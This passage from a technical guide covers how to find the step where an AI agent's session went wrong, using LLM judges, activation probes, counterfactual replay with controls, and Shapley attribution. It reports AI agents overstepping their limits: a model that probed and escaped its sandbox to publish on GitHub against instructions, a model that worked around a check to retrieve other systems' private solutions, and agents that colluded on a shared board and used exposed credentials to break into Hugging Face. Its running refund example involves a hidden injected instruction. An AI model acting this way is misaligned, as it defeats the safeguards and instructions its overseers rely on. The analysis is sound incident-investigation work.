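A third group of researchers looks inside models that nobody trained for this task. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. For each token *a* that follows a text *s*, they calculate:

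$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here, π\* is the probability that the later version gives the token, π_ref is the probability that the earlier version gives it, and β is a positive constant. Suppose the earlier version gives a token in the refund request a probability of 10% and the later version gives it 2%. The ratio is 0.2, and its logarithm is about −1.6. This is a low score, so training has made the model less likely to write that token. Oh and colleagues combine the token scores for each step and choose the step with the lowest result.

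They call the score "progress advantage" because, in theory, it measures how much better an action is than the model's average choice at that point. The theory assumes that training found the best possible solution to its objective, which they concede outsiders can hardly check for a published model. They say the method rivals AgenTracer on the Magentic-One traces. However, they chose how to combine token scores separately for each application, which could make the results look better than they would on new traces. A team also needs the weights of both versions of the model, which rules out most commercial models.

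A judge's activations may also contain information about the mistake that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the wrong step from a model's activations. On the short Who&When traces, the probes found the labelled step 37% to 48% of the time, while the best prompt for each model found it 11% to 24% of the time.

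Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and try to close it with a method called grafting. They identify which parts of the model attend most to the wrong step and which parts write the answer, then feed the first group's choice into the second. Grafting beat every prompt they tried, for all seven models and both parts of the dataset.

"Knows" may be too strong a word. The probe learned from labelled traces in the same dataset, while the prompted model saw none, so the probe could have learned what kind of step the annotators usually blamed. The grafting result is better evidence that the models hold usable information, although labelled traces guided the choice of which parts to connect. Neither experiment covers the large models that a team would normally use as judges.

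### Step accuracies reported in 2026

The table gives the highest score from each of four papers on each part of Who&When that the paper covers. "Short" means the 126 traces from generated teams, and "long" means the 58 from Magentic-One.

| Traces | Method | Model | Correct answer supplied? | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | FALAT, Rafi and colleagues | MiniMax 2.5 | No | 46.0% |
| Short, half of them | SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 47.6% |
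| Short, about half | Direct prompt, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 52.4% |
| Long | FALAT, Rafi and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 29.1% |
| Long, half of them | SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 34.5% |
| Long, about half | Direct prompt, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 39.3% |
| Short and long together | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Not stated | 52.7% |

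These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the test traces, the models and possibly the information in the prompt differ. The samples are also small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the long traces are consistent with a test set of 28, in which case 39.3% would be 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 58%. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen its labels during training.

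Comparisons within one paper are safer. With GLM-5.2 as the judge throughout, DeFA was correct roughly three times as often as an all-at-once prompt, so the method matters. The model matters too. On the short traces, Zheng and colleagues' direct prompts scored 8% to 22% with the small open models and 43% to 52% with commercial ones. These figures show that greater capability helps once the difference is large enough, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reliably help. A team with access to a strong model should try a careful prompt before it builds anything more complex.

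Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose developers inserted the errors. On 300 of its text traces, Deng and colleagues report 68% to 72% for the all-at-once judge and 76% to 80% for DeFA. More reliable labels may explain part of the difference. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and if so, a judge would do worse on a real incident than on this benchmark.

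### Long traces

Trace length is still the main obstacle. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 45.8% of the Who&When traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. It still did better on these longer traces than every other method Deng and colleagues tested. Who&When has no traces longer than 130 steps, so its scores can't show how well a judge would do on a session with 400.

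Huo and colleagues describe RootSE, a benchmark of traces from coding agents. Their accompanying method hides material that matches known irrelevant patterns and lets the judge retrieve details as needed. They give no scores but say that even the best models achieve only "modest accuracy" at finding the failure point in long sessions.

Dividing a long trace into segments helps the judge find the wrong step. DeFA shows the judge one segment in full and summaries of the others, so that the judge can see where information came from and what later happened to it. Without segments, DeFA's accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. But the summaries can hide the mistake. For example, a summary of the disk session's first segment might read "the agent planned to delete old, large folders", which leaves out the fact that the plan made no exception for backups.

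When a trace is long, asking for a region is more realistic than asking for an exact step. FALAT named the exact step in 22% to 29% of the long Who&When traces, depending on the model, but came within five steps in 43% to 53%. Instead of reading several hundred steps, a person can read the eleven-step window that covers five steps either side of the named step, and choose the two or three worth re-running.

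Before relying on a judge, a team should try it on 20 or 30 of its own labelled failures, including some of the longest. The most useful score is how often the judge's candidates include the labelled step, because the search can fail if that step is missing, whereas a wrong candidate adds only a few continuations to run.

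## Test a candidate step by re-running the session from it

If the decision at step 2 caused the refund, a different decision there should have prevented it. A team with a replayable recording can check this by rebuilding the session up to step 2, changing something, letting the agent continue live and counting how often the refund still happens.

Researchers seldom test a step this way. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found only one paper that restored a session partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

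### Five things to change

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's tool, offers five interventions. Each leaves the earlier steps as recorded and lets the agent decide everything afterwards.

| Intervention | In the refund session | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The model decides again at step 2, from the same prompt | How often the session ends differently with no correction at all |
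| Force an action | The agent passes the case to a colleague at step 2 | Whether that action prevents the loss |
| Change a tool result | The order lookup returns "already refunded" | Whether the agent takes the result into account |
| Edit the context | The team deletes the hidden instruction from the customer's message | Whether that text led to the decision |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step 2 | Whether the other model handles the same situation better |

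Redrawing is the natural first test because the investigator doesn't need a theory of what went wrong. Forcing an action tests a particular repair, but the investigator picks that action with hindsight, and success doesn't show that the agent would ever have chosen it. Forcing the agent to do nothing would also prevent the refund, but it would block every legitimate refund too.

Editing the context comes closest to explaining the decision, but deleting the hidden instruction also shortens the message and may change how it reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose testing a placebo, which is harmless text of the same length. They also suggest attributing the same text to a different source. In an experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected wrong claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers presented the claims as coming from a user, a tool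 or a stored memory. A team could move the hidden instruction from the customer's message into the order lookup and see whether the agent still obeys it.

An edited history can contradict the environment. Suppose a team restores the disk session just after the deletion and edits the history so that the agent appears to have kept the backups. The folder is still missing, so the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend branching before the damage, or changing the history and the environment together. The environment alone can affect performance a good deal. They cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correctly reset repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

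Swapping the model has a similar weakness, because the new model continues from a prefix that it didn't write. If it does badly from step 2, that may be weak evidence of how it would have handled the session from the start.

Sometimes a step can be tested without continuing the whole session. Dreadnode's guide to its testing tool distinguishes resampling one turn, which calls the model but runs no tools, from branching mid-session with tools running. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses single-turn resampling to find faults in how an agent manages its context. It holds the prefix fixed, edits what the model can read at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited versions. For the refund, 20 such samples would almost be enough to test the step, because the payment follows directly from the decision. They wouldn't be enough for the disk session, because an agent that repeats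 the bad plan at step 2 may still abandon it at step 6.

### The refund session with invented numbers

Suppose the team redraws each of the four steps 20 times and checks the payment system for a refund after every continuation. A step's effect is the share of its continuations in which the agent did not issue the refund. The counts in this table are invented.

| Step redrawn | Refunds in 20 continuations | Refund rate, with 95% interval | Effect |
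|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 9 | 0.45 (0.26 to 0.66) | 0.55 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 8 | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.61) | 0.60 |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 20 | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.00) | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 20 | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.00) | 0 |

These are Wilson intervals, which Shah also uses for the rates. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* continuations, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

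$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width when the agent pays the refund in all 20 attempts, wrongly implying that 20 attempts are enough to be certain the agent always pays. The Wilson interval includes true rates as low as 84%.

Redrawing step 1, the harmless order lookup, seems to prevent more than half of the refunds because everything after a redrawn step runs live. The agent looks up the order again and then makes a fresh decision at step 2, which leads to a refund about 40% of the time. Redrawing step 1 produced nine refunds, and the team would expect about eight if that step had no influence.

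Shah's point-of-commitment rule deals with this by choosing the latest step with a measurable effect. Redrawing step 3 or step 4 never prevents the refund, because the agent has already decided, so the rule selects step 2.

The rule would still select step 2 if step 1 had mattered too. A team can check for this by comparing the refund rates after redrawing each step. Two refunds after redrawing step 1, against eight after redrawing step 2, would suggest that the original lookup had made the bad decision more likely, perhaps by returning misleading details. Nine refunds against eight would not suggest that the lookup had this effect.

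Whether an effect counts as measurable depends on the type of interval. Shah uses a bootstrap interval, which comes from drawing 20 outcomes at random from the 20 observed, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the effect many times. If all 20 outcomes were refunds, every draw gives an effect of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. This understates the uncertainty, since the Wilson interval for the same data includes effects of up to 0.16.

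The bootstrap also often misses a small effect. With the common percentile version, the interval excludes zero only if at least four of the 20 continuations avoid the refund. If deciding again at step 3 avoided the refund one time in ten, a test would reach four only about 13% of the time, so the rule would usually place the commitment too early.

This caution helps when the outcome function makes mistakes. If a language-model grader wrongly scores one refund as "no refund", that error won't move the point of commitment to step 4. Shah prefers rule-based outcome functions because of such errors, and payment records are an obvious choice for checking refunds.

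### The cost of testing every step

The four tests take 80 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so the agent takes 200 steps in all, as many as in 50 complete sessions. For a session of 100 steps, the same method takes 2,000 continuations and 101,000 steps, as many as in about 1,010 complete sessions.

Rare outcomes cost more. The table gives the number of continuations needed for a 95% chance of at least one rescue.

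| Chance that deciding again prevents the failure | Continuations needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The failure can also be rare. Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction in only 2% of continuations from step 2. A batch of 20 will probably contain no refunds. That is enough to show that the recorded decision was unusual, but too few to estimate how often it happens. If the team rewrites the agent's instructions and wants to show that the rate dropped from 2% to 1%, it needs roughly 2,300 continuations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

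The simplest way to run fewer continuations is to test only the steps that a judge or a person has shortlisted. Three candidates take 60 continuations, however long the session is. A trained predictor can also choose the candidates. *Zero-Replay Debugging and the Event Knowledge Graph* (2026), a blog post about one such predictor, reports that the predictor raised the recall of its five top-ranked events from 0.73 to 0.93 on unfamiliar kinds of trace, without replaying any traces.

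Binary search is a more thorough method, which researchers developed to label the first error in very large numbers of wrong mathematical solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds that error by cutting a solution at a chosen step and sampling new endings from there. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) states the rule that if any ending sampled from the middle step reaches the right answer, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half.

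This search returns the first step after which no sampled ending succeeds, which in an agent's session is the point of commitment. In the refund session, the team would redraw step 3 first and get 20 refunds, so the commitment must be earlier. It would then redraw step 2 and find that some continuations avoid the refund, so step 2 is the point of commitment. These two tests use 40 continuations and give the same result as testing all four steps. A 64-step session would take about 120 continuations instead of 1,280.

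This kind of search works only if rescue is possible up to some step and impossible after it, which is true in principle. If deciding again at step 6 of the disk session can save the backups, deciding again at step 2 can too, because the agent might repeat its original choices until step 6 and then choose differently. But the chance of that may be too small to show up in 20 continuations. If each continuation has a 10% chance of rescue, all 20 will fail about 12% of the time, and the search will then move into the wrong half. Before accepting the result, the team should resample the selected step and the one after it, with more continuations from each.

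The search can start somewhere other than the middle. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) chooses the starting point based on the problem's difficulty, which reduces the number of tests from three to two in its example. For an agent's trace, the candidate step that a judge ranks highest would be a sensible starting point.

Not every test needs 20 continuations. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), also about mathematical reasoning, criticises fixed sampling budgets as inefficient. During a search, the team only needs to know whether a rescue is possible, so it can stop at the first rescue. At step 2 of the refund session, that would take fewer than two continuations on average. But a batch that stops at the first rescue gives a biased estimate of the rescue rate, so the team should run a fresh batch of fixed size for the step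 it reports.

### When two steps share the blame

Redrawing one step at a time gives confusing results when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the company now requires two approvals for a refund, one from the support agent and one from a fraud-checking agent that reads the message independently. In the recorded session, both wrongly approved. Each agent wrongly approves 30% of the time when the team redraws its decision.

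Here *v*(*S*) is the probability of a refund when the decisions in the set *S* stay as recorded and the agents make the others again. A is the support agent's decision, and B is the fraud check.

- With both decisions redrawn, both agents have to go wrong again, so *v*(∅) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- With only one kept, the other has to go wrong again, so *v*({A}) = *v*({B}) = 0.30.
- With both kept, the refund always happens, so *v*({A, B}) = 1.

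If the team keeps B as recorded and redraws A, the refund rate falls from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. Redrawing B while keeping A has the same effect. These effects add up to 1.40, which is too much, because redrawing both lowers the refund rate by only 0.91. If the team instead measures A's effect while B is also redrawn, it gets 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. B's effect measured this way is also 0.21, and the total of 0.42 is less than 0.91.

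The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the orders in which the recorded decisions could be put back. With two decisions there are two orders. If A goes back first, it raises the refund rate by 0.21, and if it goes back second, by 0.70:

$$\phi_A = \frac{(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)}{2} = \frac{0.21 + 0.70}{2} = 0.455$$

B gets the same by symmetry, and the two values sum to 0.91, which is exactly the total effect.

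Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on a synthetic model with the same probabilities and a third step that does nothing. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that matter and close to zero for the third. The three estimates summed to 0.909. Shah's other test used a three-step synthetic model in which only the middle step matters, and the tool correctly identified that step.

Shah wrote the models and knew the right answers, so both tests mainly show that the estimators do their arithmetic correctly. That is worth checking, because a tool that failed these tests would be useless. Real sessions also have changing tool results, imperfect graders and later decisions that depend on earlier ones. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no numerical action-match rate and doesn't compare restored sessions with live ones.

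The calculation also requires some odd sessions. To find *v*({B}), the team keeps the fraud check's approval and redraws the support agent's decision. This works because the two agents decide independently. If the fraud check had been replying to the support agent, its recorded reply might approve a refund that nobody had proposed.

The number of continuations required also limits the method. Ten steps have 1,024 possible sets, so running 20 continuations for each set would take 20,480. Shah instead samples random orders and stops at a fixed budget. A team with only two or three shortlisted steps can calculate the values directly. The result with every step kept is already known, so the remaining sets take 60 continuations for two steps and 140 for three.

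### DoVer's tests of suspected mistakes

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, skips the question of how often the agent would have chosen differently and tries to repair the session. It has four stages:

1. A language model divides the trace into separate attempts at the task, cutting wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and agent and gives its reason.
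3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the coordinating agent's plan or to its instruction to another agent.
4. DoVer restores the session from a checkpoint just before the suspected step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

DoVer then gives each suspicion one of four verdicts. A suspicion is "validated" if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, DoVer checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many intermediate milestones they reached. The suspicion is "partially validated" if at least two runs followed the edit and got more than 20% further than the original, and "refuted" if they followed it but didn't get that far. All other cases are "inconclusive".

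| Failed tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, other Level 1 tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as turning 18% to 28% of failures into successes and validating or refuting 30% to 60% of the suspicions. The first range is a share of individual runs after an edit, not of failed sessions. A session with four attempts gets four edits and twelve runs, so the share of sessions with at least one success could be higher. On GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems, 49% of runs succeeded. That figure covers only the 141 of 214 failed sessions for which DoVer produced an edit. It produced none for the others, partly because the model sometimes found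 no mistake.

One validated suspicion was about the search through NASA's picture archive that annotators had found hard to label. In the first attempt, the browsing agent scrolled through the archive and kept missing the right dates. DoVer told it to search within the first week of August 2015 for pictures with certain keywords, and the agents then found the correct architectural firm. This is good evidence that a better instruction could have rescued the first attempt, but it doesn't show which mistake mattered in the other three attempts.

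On a question about a train timetable, DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened that file. When told to open it, the agent did so and the task failed again, which refuted DoVer's explanation.

"Refuted" is too strong as a general verdict, though. If a session contains two mistakes that are each enough to cause failure, DoVer could wrongly rule out both, because correcting one leaves the other in place. A badly written correction could also lead it to rule out a real mistake.

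The inconclusive verdicts helped reveal what the agents were unable to do. In one session, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive sessions that no change to the coordinating agent's instructions could have repaired before.

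Two features of the experiment make the success rates hard to interpret. First, the model that writes the edit has the correct answer in its prompt. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, but knowing where a search should end makes it easier to give good directions. Second, the experiment has no control group of sessions resumed from the same step without an edit. If a session had a 30% chance of succeeding without the edit, at least two of three runs would still succeed about 22% of the time, and DoVer would then validate whatever suspicion it was testing.

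Ma and colleagues did compare DoVer with two methods in which the model criticises its final answer and tries to improve it. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA sessions from Who&When. This suggests criticism at the end of a long session comes too late, but the comparison doesn't replace the missing control.

### SymTrace's comparison of restarts and targeted repairs

Luan and colleagues included more controls when they tried to repair their 536 failed web sessions.

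| Method | Attempts allowed | Sessions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart, with a request to reflect on the old answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart, with general criticism of the old answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Resume at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Resume at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume at a suspicious step, with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

SymTrace finds suspicious steps by using fixed rules to look for symptoms such as a broken constraint, a repeated action or an error the agents ignored. A language model confirms or rejects each symptom, and SymTrace resumes the session at the first step whose score passes a threshold. The prompt at that step names the symptom and quotes the evidence. It is written without access to the correct answer, unlike DoVer's edits.

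One targeted repair fixed 108 sessions, while up to three restarts fixed 37. The random-step and last-step results show that resuming partway through does not by itself explain the gain. However, the random-step prompt contained only a general instruction to check the work and didn't mention a symptom. The targeted repair therefore differed from the random-step repair in both the choice of step and the advice, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Giving the general prompt at the suspicious step would have separated them.

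The restarts may also have been weaker than ordinary restarts. Luan and colleagues prompted the agents to return "only the final answer" and a short note on the evidence needed, which doesn't suit the 70 of the 200 original tasks that involve changing something on a website. According to the published counts, they captured 1,021 model calls across the plain restarts. But there should have been at least 1,534 attempts, because each of the 499 sessions that never succeeded got three and each of the others got at least one. Either many attempts ended before the agents called a model, or the recorder missed calls. The 6.90% is probably a poor guide to how often a normal restart would work, and the paper's comparison of calls per repair deserves little weight.

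### A success doesn't prove the diagnosis

A full restart can succeed by luck, because outcomes vary widely between runs. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful sessions three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

The outcome function may also accept a session that still contains the mistake. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original session failed because the pages that the agents extracted didn't contain the weather data. After a restart, the agents still didn't find the data, but they answered 30% from general knowledge of Chicago's weather. The grader accepted this answer, even though the agents admitted that they were relying on general patterns.

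When a session resumes from a fixed prefix, chance still affects the later steps, and there are new ways for a wrong diagnosis to look right. The interruption may make the agent more careful, whatever the correction says. The correction may also supply information the original agent could not have known, or work around an earlier mistake without removing it.

Trying more corrections makes a lucky success more likely. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small changes to a step and holds the step responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. Suppose a session recovers by itself 5% of the time. With five proposals, a step that had nothing to do with the failure would be held responsible about 23% of the time. (Where CausalFlow can't run the later steps, it has a model predict them, so some of its results aren't tests at all.)

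### The control run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a control that deals with spontaneous recovery. They restore the session to the chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they restore it again, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue another five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes with the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

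Canale and Soulis tested 13 models as diagnosers on 62 failures from a simulated online shop. Each diagnoser read the trace and could replace one action at one step. Any free text in the replacement was discarded so that it couldn't coach the agent. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a replacement that worked. Very little of the 51.3-point gain can be luck, because the study kept only failures that rarely recovered by themselves (3.5% of the time on average). Real incidents aren't filtered this way, so it is more important to compare them with re-runs that change nothing.

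Repeating the original action is not the same as letting the agent decide again, and the refund session shows why a team may want both controls. Suppose the suspected cause is the hidden instruction. These counts are again invented:

| What the team does at step 2 | Refunds in 20 continuations |
|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded decision | 20 |
| Lets the agent decide again from the same prompt | 8 |
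| Replaces an ordinary sentence in the message with neutral text, then lets the agent decide again | 8 |
| Replaces the hidden instruction with neutral text of the same length, then lets the agent decide again | 0 |

The agent avoids 12 of the 20 refunds simply by deciding again, so the evidence against the instruction is the drop from eight refunds to zero when it is removed. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (by Fisher's exact test). A drop from eight to four would be weak evidence, since chance produces a difference of that size about 30% of the time. The third row shows that editing the message makes no difference by itself.

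If the team has already tested every step, these controls need only 40 more continuations. Keeping the recorded decision and continuing is the same test as redrawing step 3, and the second row is the original test of step 2.

A correction can also be tried at a step other than the candidate, as a wrong-step control. If a reminder to follow company policy works as well at step 1 as at the candidate, step 2, the agent probably needed reminding in general, and the success doesn't show that step 2 was the mistake. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a method called REFLECT uses both a placebo and a wrong-step control, but runs them at temperature 0.2 and the repair at temperature zero. All the groups should use the same settings, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the temperature.

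One further control compares the restored session with a live one, with no edits to either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment five times each, and in every case the five copies behaved identically. Yet at the higher of two rates of random tool failure, the copies differed from the live run in 20 of the 24. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once they included it, the differences disappeared. Two groups of continuations restored from the same faulty copy can still be compared with each other, but the result may not apply to the session that actually failed. (In this test, which used a fixed script instead of a model, the final outcomes were the same in all 24 cases, so the practical harm is unknown.)

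A repair can pass all of these controls without identifying where the failure began. Canale and Soulis say their score rewards an effective intervention, which need not be the earliest cause. In the disk session, forcing the agent to stop at the warning in step 6 would save the backups every time and beat any placebo, even though the plan to delete them dates from step 2.

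## Investigate an incident in which an agent exceeded its instructions

The disk-cleaning agent freed enough space, but it deleted the backups to do so. When an agent completes its task but breaks a rule along the way, the outcome function becomes a constraint that the agent has to respect throughout the session.

Let *C* be 1 if the first *t* steps of a session τ contain a breach, and 0 if they don't. The first breach is then:

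$$b = \min\{t : C(\tau_{1:t}) = 1\}$$

An agent can recover from a bad search or a failed test, but *C* stays at 1 after a breach. Restoring the backups from another copy would limit the damage, but the agent would still have deleted them.

Task success also becomes a poor way to judge repairs. A team that re-runs the session and counts only successes may favour an agent that frees space by deleting backups. The team has to count breaches of instructions separately, and accept that an agent that stops to ask a question may not finish the task.

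The breach seldom shows where the trouble began, so investigators also look for two other steps. One is the first stated intention, where the agent first writes that it will take the forbidden action. The other is the first decision that made the breach likely. Let *q*ₜ be the share of continuations that end in a breach when the first *t* steps stay fixed:

$$h = \min\{t : q_t \geq 0.5\}$$

The threshold of one half is arbitrary, so the team should choose it before running any continuations. In the earlier invented figures, the agent still deleted the backups in three out of ten continuations when it planned again. Suppose it deletes them in six out of ten when the recorded plan is kept. The plan at step 2 is then the decision that made the breach likely, because it raises the rate above one half. The agent first states its intention at step 4, when it puts the backups folder on its list,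 and commits the breach at step 7.

### The model that published on GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

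The model found a real improvement to the training method and submitted it on GitHub. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

The session can be divided into four events:

| Event | Possible role | What an investigator would check |
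|---|---|---|
| The model follows the benchmark's instruction instead of OpenAI's | First decision that made the breach likely | Whether the Slack instruction was still in the prompt |
| The sandbox blocks the submission, and the model keeps trying | Another candidate for that decision | How often the model stops if it decides again here |
| The model starts looking for a way around the sandbox | First breach of the sandbox's limits | The first action with that purpose |
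| The model publishes on GitHub | First breach of the Slack-only rule | The time of the submission |

This division is an inference from a short public account. OpenAI hasn't published the trace or the model's reasoning about the two instructions, and doesn't say whether the model detected the conflict between them.

Earlier models may have made the same choice between the instructions. According to OpenAI, they failed to find a weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the GitHub submission, which suggests that they too had followed the benchmark's instruction and that the sandbox had hidden the fault. If so, the decision to keep trying after the block did more to make this breach likely than the choice of instruction did. A clear order of precedence between instructions would address the choice, and a rule to stop and report when the sandbox blocks an action would address the persistence.

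The model may also have forgotten the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions and trained the new model to do better. An investigator with the trace could check whether the instruction was still in the prompt when the model chose GitHub, then re-run the session from that point with a reminder. If the model still chose GitHub, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

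### Steps that each look acceptable

In the post's second case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them. An automatic check blocked the first attempt, and the model changed its approach to avoid triggering the check. It stated this purpose openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

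An investigator could reasonably place the first breach at the agent's first attempt to get other people's private solutions, before a check had blocked any of its actions. OpenAI presents the incident as a sequence in which each step can look acceptable although nobody would approve the result. That is true of the later steps, which a check on single actions might well allow, but the first attempt is harder to excuse.

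Suppose a company requires approval to refund a customer more than $100 for one order, but the refund tool checks only the size of each payment. The agent refunds $240 in three payments of $80. The tool accepts all three, but the second breaks the rule because it brings the total to $160. The agent may have written that it would split the amount before it made the first payment.

This is why *C* in the formula takes all the steps so far, not just the latest one. It also means that someone must have written a rule about the total. If the company's only rule was a limit on single payments, the agent broke no rule. The investigator should then report the loss and propose a better rule, without pretending it already applied.

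### How investigators read the Hugging Face traces

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can exploit a given weakness in software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

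OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own, published the same day, is 37 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

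The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used free model access worth about $400,000. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 traces with the agents' full reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents searched every trace for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or considering whether to warn humans. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

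The traces had no timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent had learned the time, for instance from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and estimated them the same way, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

They also checked how much of the activity their traces covered. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied almost every trace that mentioned the board.

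With the larger set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and the agent but not the action behind six more. They conclude that their traces cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since the true share could be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. Without this check, they might have published conclusions drawn from less than a third of the activity.

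### When the attack began

The main dates come from Wijk and colleagues and from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run can't reach a file it needs and tries to get internet access |
| May 12 | Another agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| May 13 | An agent in training uses a Hugging Face access token that someone had exposed online |
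| July 8 | An agent starts the message board later used in the attack |
| July 9 | The same agent raises the idea of using someone's Hugging Face credentials |
| July 10 | Another agent finds exposed credentials and confirms that they work |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |

On July 8, agents in the July evaluation first broke the rule that they should work separately, but agents had been breaking it in training since May. Anyone who begins with the July traces will therefore date the behaviour about two months too late. The OpenAI staff who restarted the evaluations on July 7 had removed an earlier board without recognising its significance. In July, agents first stated an intention to use other people's credentials a day before they first used them.

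An accountability review should also cover the people involved. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run using the board and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The decision that made the attack likely is less certain, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives one strong clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. For many agents, the important decision was probably to keep going after concluding that their task was impossible, much as the other model kept going when the sandbox blocked it.

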